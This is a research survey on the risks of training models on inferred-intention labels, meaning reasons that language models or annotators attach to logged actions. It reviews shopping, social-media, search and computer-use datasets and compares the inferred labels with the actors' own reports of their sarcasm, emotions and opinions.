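# Risks of supervising models with inferred intentions instead of observed behavior

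## What is an inferred-intention label, and why train on one?

Systems that learn to imitate or assist people learn mostly from records of behavior, such as pages opened, buttons clicked, steering angles and sentences typed. These records show what people did but seldom why. Researchers increasingly attach a reason to each recorded action, and often a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write more of it) supplies that reason without anyone having asked the person. An inferred-intention label is a statement of purpose, goal or reason that a human or model (the labeller) adds to a record of what a different person or system (the actor) did.

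A model trained on clicks learns from what users did. If the training data also includes inferred reasons for those clicks, the model learns partly from a labeller's opinion, and nothing in the training file marks that opinion as less certain than the click. Whether the inferred reasons are worth adding depends on how often they are right and how the wrong ones affect the model.

### The observed record

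An observed record contains the situation an actor faced (*o*), the action they took (*a*) and the outcome. For a shopper on Amazon, *o* might be a page of search results for pressure washers, *a* might be a click on one of them, and the outcome might be a purchase.

Interpretation enters the behavioral record as well as the label, because a recorded action is already a selective measurement. Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, describe behavioral logs as "traces of human behavior seen through the lenses of sensors". Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, logged 28,904 actions by 51 Amazon customers through a browser plug-in. To protect privacy, the plug-in skipped the checkout page, so the researchers inferred each purchase from a click on a button such as "buy now". They split the stream of actions into sessions wherever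 more than 78 minutes passed without an action, and also at clicks that signalled a purchase. They discarded sessions of fewer than five actions, and for their experiments they dropped scrolling, which made up two thirds of the log. The full log has no entry for leaving the site, but the filtered version contains 208 "terminate" actions, which the researchers apparently derived from the points where sessions stopped.

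Someone who doubts a click log can compare it with a screen recording, but they can't check an inferred motive this way because no recording shows a motive.

### One exit, several reasons

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, wanted a model that predicts a shopper's next action and gives a reason for it. Their 31,865 real Amazon sessions didn't include shoppers' reasons, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, to write one for every action. They gave it the page, the action and an example taken from real shoppers thinking aloud. Their prompt also defined one action in advance, telling the model that a shopper who closes the browser window "didn't find any desired product" and decided to leave. A closed window ends 27,433 of these sessions, or 86%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, worked with 52,137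 sessions from the same collection and gave their labelling model the same rule.

One of those shoppers searches for a pressure washer, opens two product pages, goes back to the results and closes the window. The log is the same whether she disliked everything she saw, stopped because the phone rang, bought the same washer from a hardware store in another tab, or finished comparing prices and plans to order on payday.

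Research on web search suggests that such a mixture exists. Dumais and colleagues point out that a person who leaves a results page without clicking may have failed to find the answer or may have read it on the page itself. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts usually count a search without clicks as a sign of dissatisfaction, although in many cases the user got what they wanted. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) collected searchers' reasons as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, and one exit in five had to do with neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. The proportions may differ for shopping, but a rule that gave every exit the same explanation would have failed badly in web search.

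### The label as a sample from a guess

Write *z* for the label. The labeller cannot read *z* off the record. What the labeller has is a set of candidate reasons, some more likely than others, from which one ends up on the page. In symbols,

*z* ~ *q*(*z* | *o*, *a*, and whatever else the labeller sees),

where *q* is the labeller's guess, a probability distribution over possible reasons, and the sign ~ means "is a sample from". "Whatever else" can include instructions, worked examples, the rest of the session and sometimes the outcome. The short form is *q*(*z* | *o*, *a*). It is a different thing from *p*(*z* | *o*, *a*), the actual spread of reasons among people who took action *a* in situation *o*, and a label is only as good as the match between the two.

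A careful labeller would get from the record to the reason by Bayes' rule, which is how *MindZero* (2026), a method for tracking a user's beliefs and goals from a running series of actions, frames the task. In the notation used here,

*p*(*z* | *o*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) × *p*(*z* | *o*).

The first factor is how likely a person with reason *z* would be to do *a*. The second is how common that reason was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people on a results page want to buy today and 40% are only comparing prices, and that 20% of buyers and 60% of comparers close the window at this point. Among those who close it, comparers outnumber buyers two to one (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 against 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). If the starting shares were 90% and 10% instead, buyers would outnumber comparers three to one. The record of a single exit doesn't show which starting shares are right,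 so the labeller has to assume them. Label content that comes from the labeller's assumptions and not from the record is projection.

Hardly anyone does this calculation in full. *MindZero* gives two reasons why it can be intractable: the possible mental states are endless, and scoring each one means planning out what a person in that state would do. A language model that writes a sentence of explanation skips the calculation, and its *q* is whatever its training and prompt produce. The rule about closed windows tightly constrains that *q*, so thousands of labels will agree with one another, but their agreement is evidence only of the rule. The training file also doesn't record uncertainty, because it holds one sentence per action whether the labeller would have put its chances of being right at 40% or at 95%.

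### Who writes the label

A first-party label comes from the actor. A third-party label comes from another person who reads the record or a model that processes it. These labellers differ mostly in what information they have besides the recorded behavior. The shopper remembers the phone ringing. A researcher reading her session has the log and some experience of shopping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its instructions and a simplified version of the page's code, without the photographs and layout the shopper saw.

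Dumais and colleagues describe an office communication system whose logs showed that people were more likely to answer the phone when their status was "busy". A survey provided the explanation missing from the logs, which was that busy people assumed a call was important because the caller had chosen to phone instead of sending an email. An outside labeller might have thought of that explanation, but it is not the obvious guess.

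First-party labels are reports from people with unusually good access to their own intentions, but they can still be incomplete or wrong. Zhang and colleagues object that shoppers' own accounts may leave out implicit or unconscious factors. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people struggle to put their motives into words even when asked.

Most of the labels discussed so far are rationales, texts that give reasons for an action or answer and serve as training targets. Models are usually trained on them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. This teaches the model to produce a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before committing to an answer or action.

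*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about explaining the decisions of language software, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. The same distinction applies to explanations of what people do. "I couldn't find a washer I liked" is a plausible explanation for nearly every closed window, but we don't know how often it is faithful. The paper gives the example of a program trained to imitate human-written explanations. This training rewards text that sounds right but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. The paper adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on it.

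Both shopping teams acknowledge this. Lu and colleagues write that their synthetic reasons are meant only to help the model predict actions, not to replicate human thought, and they recommend real think-aloud recordings to anyone who needs to know why users behave as they do. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that intention is not observable in shopping logs and cannot be reliably reconstructed from clicks and page code. These caveats are fair, but they are in tension with Lu and colleagues' own conclusion that their results show the importance of modeling "why they do it". People who use a dataset may also never read the caveats in the paper that describes it.

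### What the label is for

The same sentence about the shopper can do three different jobs, and a mistake in it costs something different in each.

The label can be a training target. Lu and colleagues fed whole sessions to their models and scored them on how well they predicted the words of the reason and the action, but not the words of the page. The model then has to learn to produce every word of *z*. If the label is wrong, the model learns to state a wrong reason, even though its predictions of the action may improve, as they did for most of the models in that study.

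The label can be an extra input to the model. Wang and colleagues gave models the pages, the actions and the reasons that shoppers themselves had typed earlier in the session, and asked them to predict the next action. Zhao and colleagues similarly used inferred motives in a personal assistant, which consults them before proposing what to do. A wrong label used this way can mislead the model, but the model also receives the clicks and pages, which may outweigh the error.

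An inferred-intention label can also be the basis of a reward or a verdict. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that estimate the reward function behind observed behavior, which scores states or actions by how much the actor seems to want them. Another system can then act to earn that reward. An example of a verdict is a search company counting every exit without a click as a failure. Its engineers then have a reason to prevent such exits, including those of people who had already found their answer. A mistaken label does the most direct harm when used in these ways, because a person or system is working to satisfy it.

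### The case for recording goals

The best argument for training on inferred intentions is that behavior alone is often the wrong thing to learn. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) imagines a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and controls it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how fast they are eaten and orders large bags, then more large bags. It predicts eating well and keeps milk in stock, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than intended and is ambivalent about keeping the pantry. More data on eating would not help, because the missing information is what the owner wants. The paper's real-world example is software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' past diagnoses. Radiologists may make as much as 25% more errors at the end of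 a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and his coauthors know of no such software that accounts for fatigue, so it learns the radiologists' tired judgments along with their expertise.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model for doing better is sonar, which turns the return time of an echo into the distance of an object. Sonar works because we know from physics how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. They want to use psychology in the same way to infer mental states from behavior. A one-sentence reason from a language model comes with no stated theory of how motives turn into clicks, so their argument supports the aim of recovering mental states much more than this way of doing it.

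Goals also carry over to new situations where copied actions do not. A model that has learned that a shopper wants a washer for under $150 can still choose one when the page changes, which it could not do if it had learned only that she clicks the third result. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies a harder case, in which people act on mistaken beliefs about how their controls respond, so copying their actions copies their mistakes. Reddy and colleagues first estimated what players of the game Lunar Lander thought the controls did, then used this to infer where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would actually get there. In a study with 12 players, the estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's true physics did, and the system could use them to assist the players. But inferred goals can also be wrong. In simulation,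 a standard method that assumed the actor understood the controls failed to learn the right reward from the misguided behavior.

Some evidence suggests that inferred motives help assistants too. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that only repeats past behavior would keep doing her homework. They observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days each, inferred motives from it and used these to guide an assistant's proposals. Across 140 ratings, the proposals met participants' underlying needs significantly better and were no less useful in the moment. The trial was small, but the participants rated the proposals themselves.

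The remaining reason to infer intentions is the cost of asking people for them. Wang and colleagues asked shoppers for their reasons through a pop-up that appeared at random with a chance of 8%. They recruited 84 people and paid them $5 for each week with at least one completed purchase session and two recorded reasons, plus a bonus for four such weeks in a row. This produced 604 reasons, about one for every 48 actions. None of the pop-up questions they list is about closing the window. Lu and colleagues instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a reason for each of the 230,965 actions in their data.

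## Which datasets record inferred intentions, and how are they made?

Language models are now used to infer people's reasons for purchases, social media posts, web searches and clicks on a computer screen, and human annotators have added reasons to driving footage. The smallest of the resulting datasets has 69 possible purposes behind 24 search queries, and the largest has more than a million for Twitter posts. Many of them are modeled on an older kind of dataset about imaginary people, and their labels are checked in the same way.

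### Commonsense about an imagined person

*Event2Mind* (2018) and *ATOMIC* (2018) are collections meant to give machines everyday knowledge of why people do things. *Event2Mind* covers the likely intents and reactions of people in short written events. ConceptNet, a general store of commonsense facts, contained only 25% of these events, and only 12% had relations resembling an intent or reaction. *ATOMIC* gathered 877,000 descriptions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each worker could give up to four likely answers. For the event "PersonX drinks coffee", both "to brew coffee" and "to buy coffee" counted as answers to what PersonX needed to do beforehand.

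Accepting both answers makes sense because PersonX is a placeholder. Any likely answer is correct, so it is reasonable to have other people judge how likely an answer is. But when the event is a specific customer's purchase, only some of the likely answers are true, and a rater who judges likelihood can't tell which. Later datasets replaced PersonX with real people but mostly still relied on raters' judgments of likelihood.

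### From PersonX to Amazon customers

*FolkScope* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) aims to explain why Amazon customers buy certain products together. Its observations are 293,449 pairs of clothing and electronics products from public Amazon data.

They first put the titles of the two products into an unfinished sentence of the form "A user bought this and that because", and had OPT-30B, a language model released by Meta, complete it. One version of the prompt left the ending open. Eighteen others steered the completion towards a relation from ConceptNet, with words such as "they both are made of" or "the person wants to". The prompts included the titles but nothing about the customer. They generated three completions for each version, which left 16.64 million candidate sentences after some cleaning.

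Mechanical Turk workers then rated samples of these sentences in two rounds while viewing the products' pictures and categories. In the first round, three workers voted on whether each of 66,097 sentences was plausible. In the second, five workers rated each of 61,274 sentences for typicality, which Yu and colleagues define as how well a sentence captures a specific feature that causes the purchase. These judgments trained classifiers, smaller models that predict the workers' ratings. The plausibility classifier scored all 16.64 million sentences, and Yu and colleagues discarded the 32.5% that fell below their threshold. In a final check, workers accepted 83.4% of a fresh sample of the remaining sentences as plausible.

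Acceptance varied widely around that average, depending on the kind of sentence. Three of the nineteen prompts are about the customer, and their acceptance averaged 64%, against 88% for the rest. For sentences beginning "as a result, the person", it was 45%. Yu and colleagues explain that titles contain clues about products, while a person's reasons are much harder to generate or guess. The collection is therefore less dependable when it records a motive than when it records, for example, that two products are made of the same material.

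High scores don't show that an inferred intention is correct either. For a pair of baby water socks and a sun shade, one completion was "he was worried about his baby's skin", and the classifiers gave it 0.98 for both plausibility and typicality. The guess is sensible, but a grandmother buying presents for a baby shower would leave the same record, and the product titles don't show that the customer was a man, a parent or worried.

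Yu and colleagues decided against extracting intentions from customers' online reviews, which are noisy and may describe the consequences of a purchase or the reasons for a rating. This is a fair objection to using reviews as labels, but a weaker one to using them to check labels. For example, a review that mentions a present for a niece could contradict a label about the buyer's own baby.

In the last stage, a program moves the labels further from the purchase by rewriting specific sentences as general ones, so that something useful "for his daughter" also becomes useful for "his offspring" and "his relative". Nearly three quarters of the 12.76 million links in the finished collection come from this rewriting. Among sentences that the classifier had scored above 0.8 for typicality, the average score from human raters was 0.62 before rewriting and 0.46 after.

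Changlong Yu is the first author of both the FolkScope and COSMO papers. *IntentionQA* (2024), a test of how well language models understand purchase intentions, cites COSMO as a large-scale system at Amazon for generating and serving commonsense knowledge.

### Posts and searches

A social media post gives a labeller more evidence of intention than a pair of products does, because people often hint at why they are writing. *Miko* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labelled 137,287 Twitter posts. LLaVA, a model that can interpret images, described any picture in the post. ChatGPT then extracted the main points and wrote ten "intentions" for each post, nine based on relations from ATOMIC and one open-ended. This produced 1.37 million intentions in total.

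One of these posts reports that a firefighter died fighting a plane fire at Dubai airport. Its ten labels include informing followers, paying tribute to the firefighter and raising awareness of airport emergency teams. The person who posted it may have had any of these purposes, or only wanted to pass on the news that flights had resumed. Three of the ten labels are about how readers will react, so they aren't the writer's intentions, but they still count towards the 1.37 million.

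Annotators rated the labels for 1,000 posts, and Lu and colleagues turned the best into a benchmark of 7,868 intentions for testing other models. A version of the language model Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned on MIKO's output got the highest average score. The benchmark shows that this model learned to write labels like MIKO's, but it can't show whether the labels from either match what the posters intended, because nobody asked the posters.

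Anand, V and Leonhardt (2024), in *Understanding the User*, were more cautious about search. Their dataset, DL-MIA, lists several possible intentions for a query such as "slow cooking food" without choosing one. They gave GPT-4 each query with passages that earlier judges had marked as relevant, and asked for five distinct intentions. After they had selected and edited the results, 16 computer scientists and graduate students matched passages to intentions and could add intentions of their own. These additions raised the number of intentions from 69 to 171, and a manual review that merged overlapping ones reduced it to 69 again. The dataset contains 2,655 judgments about which passages satisfy which intentions.

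Listing several purposes reflects what a labeller knows more accurately than one confident sentence does. But GPT-4 read the answers before it proposed the purposes, so such a dataset can't easily represent people whose search failed because none of the passages offered what they wanted.

### Reasoning added to recorded work

Computer-use agents are programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They can learn from recordings of people at work, but people don't normally write down why they make each click. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used a language model to write a reason for each click afterwards.

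For their dataset, AgentNet, paid demonstrators recorded tasks on their own computers and described each task's goal, which provided a first-party label. The researchers manually reviewed the goals for clarity and the tasks for diversity and complexity. The dataset contains 22,625 recordings, with an average of 18.6 steps. A model trained on screens and actions alone completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for such agents. The researchers concluded that the model also needed reasoning, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three roles to supply it.

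As "reflector", Claude compares the screenshots before and after a step to look for mistakes, and training skips any step that Claude judges wrong or redundant. As "generator", it receives the goal, the history, the screenshot with a red marker where the person clicked, and the code of the person's action. It then writes an observation, a line of thought and a short instruction, which the reflector reviews, mainly to check that the instruction matches the screen and the code. As "summarizer", Claude rewrites vague goals to make them more precise and scores how well the recording fits them. The same model therefore writes and checks the reasons, and it may also edit the goal, which is the only label that the demonstrator supplied.

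In one task, the demonstrator has to look up the word "Travelers" on Wikipedia and add the description to a document as a footnote. The record shows a click on a Google search box that contains "gpt". According to the added reasoning, which is written in the first person, the box holds the wrong search term and "I need to" clear it. For a click like this, the explanation is probably right, because the known goal leaves few other plausible reasons. But the "I" is misleading because it makes a third-party label look like the demonstrator's own report.

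Wang and colleagues judge the reasoning by whether it produces better agents. In one comparison on OSWorld, their longer, more reflective reasoning raised the success rate to 15.3%, from 11.5% with an earlier style. It cost about 60 cents per task to generate. This is a good test if the aim is a capable agent, which doesn't need to share a demonstrator's thoughts, but a higher success rate is not evidence that the reasoning reflects how people think while they work.

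The practice is spreading. Four of ten earlier datasets that Wang and colleagues list contain short reasoning of this kind. *CUA-Suite* (2026) applies their pipeline to a new collection of video demonstrations and adds an average of 496.7 words per step, of which 17.7 describe the action.

### Phone users who typed their own intentions

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions across 52 phone apps, with the aim of building an assistant that infers what users want from what they do. But the dataset's labels come from two different processes, neither of which involves guessing the reason for a recorded action.

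Ninety people who had agreed to let a smartphone manufacturer record their phone use supplied 13,149 of the intentions. Whenever they switched apps, the software prompted them to describe briefly what they intended to do, then recorded their actions until the next switch. Users answered before most of the actions, so they had less opportunity to adjust their answers to what happened. Someone later screened the answers for private information and shortened them into a standard form, so the published labels aren't quite the users' own words.

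Language models made up the other 59,362 intentions, or 82%. They first wrote profiles of phone users, some summarizing the real participants and others invented, and then wrote sequences of intentions to suit each profile. For one profile, the model proposed searching the shopping app Etsy for coffee mugs priced between $5 and $20 and putting the third result in the cart. UI-TARS, a computer-use agent, carried out each intention on a simulated phone. The label therefore accurately records the agent's instructions, but it isn't evidence of what a person would want.

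Another model, DeepSeek-R1, helped filter the results. The first filter removed sequences that didn't fit the profile, and the second removed attempts that didn't appear to reach their goal, leaving 59,362 of 73,640. Real users also get lost and change their minds, but the second filter removes such behavior from the generated part.

The table compares the main datasets. The last column matters most for anyone who wants to use the labels as evidence about people.

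| What was observed | What was inferred | What the labeller could see | What the label was checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATOMIC*: written descriptions of everyday events | Likely intents, needs and effects | The description | No real actor exists |
| Yu and colleagues' FolkScope: products bought together | Reasons for buying both | Two product titles | Crowd workers' views of what is plausible and typical |
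| Lu and colleagues' MIKO: Twitter posts | Purposes and effects on readers | The post and a description of its image | Annotators' views of what is typical, for 1,000 posts |
| Anand and colleagues' DL-MIA: search queries | Several possible purposes | The query and relevant passages | Annotators' matching of passages to purposes |
| Wang and colleagues' AgentNet: screen recordings | Reasoning for each step | The goal, history, screenshots and action | Review by the model that wrote it |
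| Yan and colleagues' Act2Intention, real users: phone actions | Nothing, as users stated their intentions | The user's own knowledge | The label comes from the actor |
| Yan and colleagues' Act2Intention, generated: an agent's actions | Nothing, as the intention came first | A profile and a scenario | A model's verdict on fit and success |

### What raters can detect

Most human checks of these labels measure plausibility. Act2Intention helps show how much such a check can detect, because Yan and colleagues applied it to both real intentions and ones a model had invented. Ten students rated 30 examples from each of three groups on a five-point scale of realism, without knowing which group an example came from. Real users' intentions averaged 4.19, those invented for profiles of real users averaged 3.91, and those invented for fictional profiles averaged 3.55.

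The students noticed a difference, but a label that matched nobody's intention could still score close to 4 out of 5. A similar score for a label on a real person's behavior would therefore be weak evidence that the label was true. Yan and colleagues call the exercise a limited sanity check. They were testing whether generated examples looked realistic enough to add to the benchmark, and realism is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

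Plausibility checks catch nonsense. FolkScope's classifier, for example, removed some sentences that only repeated a product title and others with obvious logical errors. But raters can't tell which of several sensible reasons explains an action, such as why a shopper closed a browser window. Pairs of FolkScope's raters agreed on plausibility about 75% of the time, but this doesn't show that the inferred reasons were correct, because people who share an assumption will agree even when it is wrong.

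The check can also remove true labels. *RIO* (Qu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) links objects in photographs to things a person might want to do with them. ChatGPT drafted the descriptions, and annotators removed those that were "irrational and unconventional". The researchers collected uncommon uses separately, such as cutting strawberries with a spoon. The filter does little harm there because the photographs don't record anyone's actual choice. If it were applied to real behavior, it could reject the correct explanation of why the office workers answered the phone more often when they were busy.

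### Checking against the actor

A stronger check is to ask the actor for a reason and compare it with a label written by someone who hasn't seen the answer. Act2Intention allows this comparison because its test data come only from real users. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned several language models to divide a stream of phone actions into segments and name the intention behind each one. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, found every boundary between segments, but its labels scored only 0.49 for similarity in meaning to the users' statements, where 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.24.

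Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided examples and found that most low scores came from labels that were too general or left out details, so a score of 0.49 doesn't mean that half the labels were wrong. The task was also comparatively easy. The screen largely reveals their example of an intention, which is ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. The app-switch box didn't prompt people to say why they wanted coffee or were buying it for someone else.

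Among the datasets in the table, only the real-user part of Act2Intention has the actor's own statement of every intention. AgentNet has the demonstrator's statement of the overall goal, but not of the reasons for individual steps. FolkScope, MIKO and DL-MIA never asked the buyer, the poster or the searcher about their intentions. OPeRA used pop-up questions to ask shoppers, but only about a small share of their actions.

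## How often is an inferred intention right, and what do labellers project?

Researchers have rarely asked shoppers or computer users whether an inferred reason was right, but they have asked social media users whether their tweets were sarcastic, which emotions their posts expressed, and where they stood on vaccines. Only sarcasm is strictly an intention, but emotions and opinions are private states that outsiders infer from the same kind of record. All three are probably easier to infer than the motive behind a click, because people usually write posts to be understood and don't usually click to communicate.

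### Scoring a guess against its author

In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and restate the sarcastic tweet plainly. Three outside annotators judged each tweet in part of the collection. The table compares their majority verdicts with the users' own labels.

| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
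|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators agreed with the author on 383 of 459 tweets, or 83%, but labelling every tweet sincere without reading it would have scored 81%, because most of the tweets were sincere. Two common measures correct for this imbalance.

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the labeller's positive answers that the author confirms, here 61 of 111, or 0.55. Recall is the share of the author's positives that the labeller found, here 61 of 87, or 0.70. The formula is

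F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.62. Someone who never answered "sarcastic" would score 0.

Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. Chance here means that both sides use each label as often as they actually did, but without regard to the tweet:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For these tweets *p*ₒ is 0.834 and *p*ₑ is 0.660, so κ is about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

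The annotators missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the sarcasm they saw was not intended. One tweet in the collection thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the writer had berated them there and accused them of lying about having a flight to catch. A reader who wasn't at the signing has little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

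Software did worse. The best sarcasm detector that Oprea and Magdy tested reached an F1 of 0.36 on tweets submitted by the people who wrote them, although it had scored 0.87 on tweets labelled by a hashtag such as #sarcasm. These programs are old, and part of the drop comes from the dataset, because F1 tends to fall when positives are rare. But none of the submitted tweets carried such a hashtag, which suggests that the detectors had learned an unusually obvious kind of sarcasm.

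### Emotions in 729 posts

The most direct comparison of human and model labellers is about emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 people in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and marked every emotion they believed each one expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled screenshots of the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

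The scores below are macro averages. Li and colleagues scored each emotion separately and then averaged the results, so grief counts as much as joy. Each group's label is its majority vote.

| Labellers | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after merging emotions into seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographically similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Demographically dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
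| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models did better only on recall. They tended to mark more emotions than the authors had, so they caught more of the right ones, but the emotions they marked were no more likely to match the author's than those marked by people similar to the author. Majority voting also lowers the human groups' recall somewhat, since an emotion that only one reader in three notices is dropped. For individual emotions, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across both kinds of labeller.

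Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the labellers' error. The last column shows that even with seven broad groups, they often chose an emotion of a different kind from the author's.

The models scored nearly perfectly on posts with explicit wording, such as "thank you" for gratitude, and badly on posts with few such cues. For example, one author labelled a post introducing a pet dove called Toki with love, excitement and optimism, though the text contains little sign of these emotions. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference.

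### Agreement among labellers

Dataset creators often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality. In Li and colleagues' study, the five models were unanimous about a given emotion on 84% of posts on average, and the human annotators on 70%. Both figures are high partly because most emotions are plainly absent from most posts, and the models' figure is higher partly because five labellers are more likely to be unanimous than six. The models were also more consistent on a correlation-based measure, but they shared at least one mistake. Authors called 6.3% of their own posts neutral, while the models' majority did so for 0.1%. A developer who checked one model's labels against another's would not have found this error.

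Human labellers also share mistakes. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts with the writers' own emotion labels and had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. Readers matched one another with an F1 of 0.57 but matched the writer with an F1 of 0.47. Taking the readers' majority label raised the second figure to 0.48. Voting removes errors that readers make independently, so the small gain suggests that many of their errors were shared.

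The readers' descriptions of the event behind each post help explain why. They were more like one another than like the author's description. F1 for the emotion was 0.34 in the quarter of posts where the readers' descriptions were furthest from the author's, compared with 0.61 in the quarter where they were closest.

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) asked 16 models to rate nine possible reasons why COVID-19 charts from Twitter were misleading. Five reasons were deliberate, such as selective reporting, and four were innocent, such as inexperience with charts. Eleven visualization experts rated a sample of the same charts. Telling the models what was wrong with each chart made their patterns of ratings more alike, but their similarity to the experts' pattern stayed moderate (0.44 to 0.73, where 1 is identical). No model reproduced the experts' distinction between errors that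 suggest intent and errors that suggest inexperience. The experts may also have been wrong, and the study did not compare any ratings with answers from the people who made the charts, so it does not measure how often models or experts are right.

### Opinions that people had not settled

Labels of people's political opinions can be checked against their survey answers. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) linked tweets by 1,129 people to their own survey answers about Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets as for, against or neutral.

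Leaving neutral survey answers aside, tweets labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown matched the survey more than 90% of the time. Labels for the opposing views were less reliable. About 30% of the people labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in a survey, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer.

The annotators identified almost none of the people with neutral survey answers, who made up 44% of respondents on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns. This is partly because "neutral" included people who said they were somewhat likely to get vaccinated. Many surveys also came months before the tweets, and people seem to tweet about a subject once they have made up their minds. But changes of mind can't explain everything, because people's answers to two surveys matched considerably more often than their tweets and survey answers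 did over the same length of time.

The annotators agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident. On the 61% of lockdown tweets where neither was very confident, their agreement fell to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. If a dataset kept these confidence ratings, its users could discount the weakest labels.

### Tests from 2026

In newer studies, inferred labels still often differ from the writers' own. Even a model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on 5,760 posts labelled by the people who wrote them reached an F1 of only 0.51 on the remaining posts. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal language model without that training, reached 0.49. Both scored slightly higher than human readers.

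In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of how calm or excited and how negative or positive speakers sounded, then compared the models' predictions with speakers' reports about themselves. For monologues that speakers rated immediately afterwards, the correlation (where 1 means perfect agreement) was close to 0 for excitement and about 0.3 for positivity. Off-the-shelf language models did no better. However, for statements about matters of great personal significance, the language model gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 for positivity, compared with near 0 for trivial content. The same model had judged which statements were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgments by hand, so the contrast needs confirmation. If it holds, inferred labels will be least reliable for routine behavior, which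 makes up most of what click logs record.

Researchers can also construct the hidden goal so that the right answer is known. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks, in which a simulated user has several goals but states only some of them. They gave language models the stated goals and the plan the user expected, and asked them to name the unstated goals. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the unstated goals, depending on the type of problem. It named exactly the unstated goals, with none missing or added, in 15% to 56% of cases. Between 5% and 25% of its answers included goals that the user did not have. None of the models asked a clarifying question unless told to, although questions improved the results considerably for some types of problem.

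These goals were random combinations of facts, so knowing what people usually want didn't help. This makes the task harder in one respect than inferring goals in ordinary life, but it isolates the skill of inferring a purpose from the record. The simulated user also never hesitates or changes its mind.

Not every recent test of inferred intent checks the inference against the person's own account. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful requests to chatbots, annotators wrote down what each user wanted after reading only the user's prompt. The paper reports that a model asked to state the intent did not reliably recover the user's goal. But nobody asked the users, so the model's answers were compared with goals that the annotators had also inferred.

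The 2026 tests with a known answer used small or open models, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 might do better. But even a better model can't recover information that the record lacks. When Bagdon and colleagues replaced the text of each post with its author's description of what had happened, their model's F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

### Purpose read into accident

Psychologists have found several consistent biases in how people infer intentions. A model trained on labellers' inferences can learn these biases, whereas many random mistakes would cancel out over a large dataset.

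Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. When asked what happened, all but one of the 34 students described the shapes as living beings doing things such as chasing or hiding. Rosset (2008), in *It's No Accident*, gave adults sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental. Under time pressure, they judged more of the actions deliberate. Rosset took this to mean that people assume actions are intentional by default and need effort to override that assumption. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) dispute that people have such a general bias.

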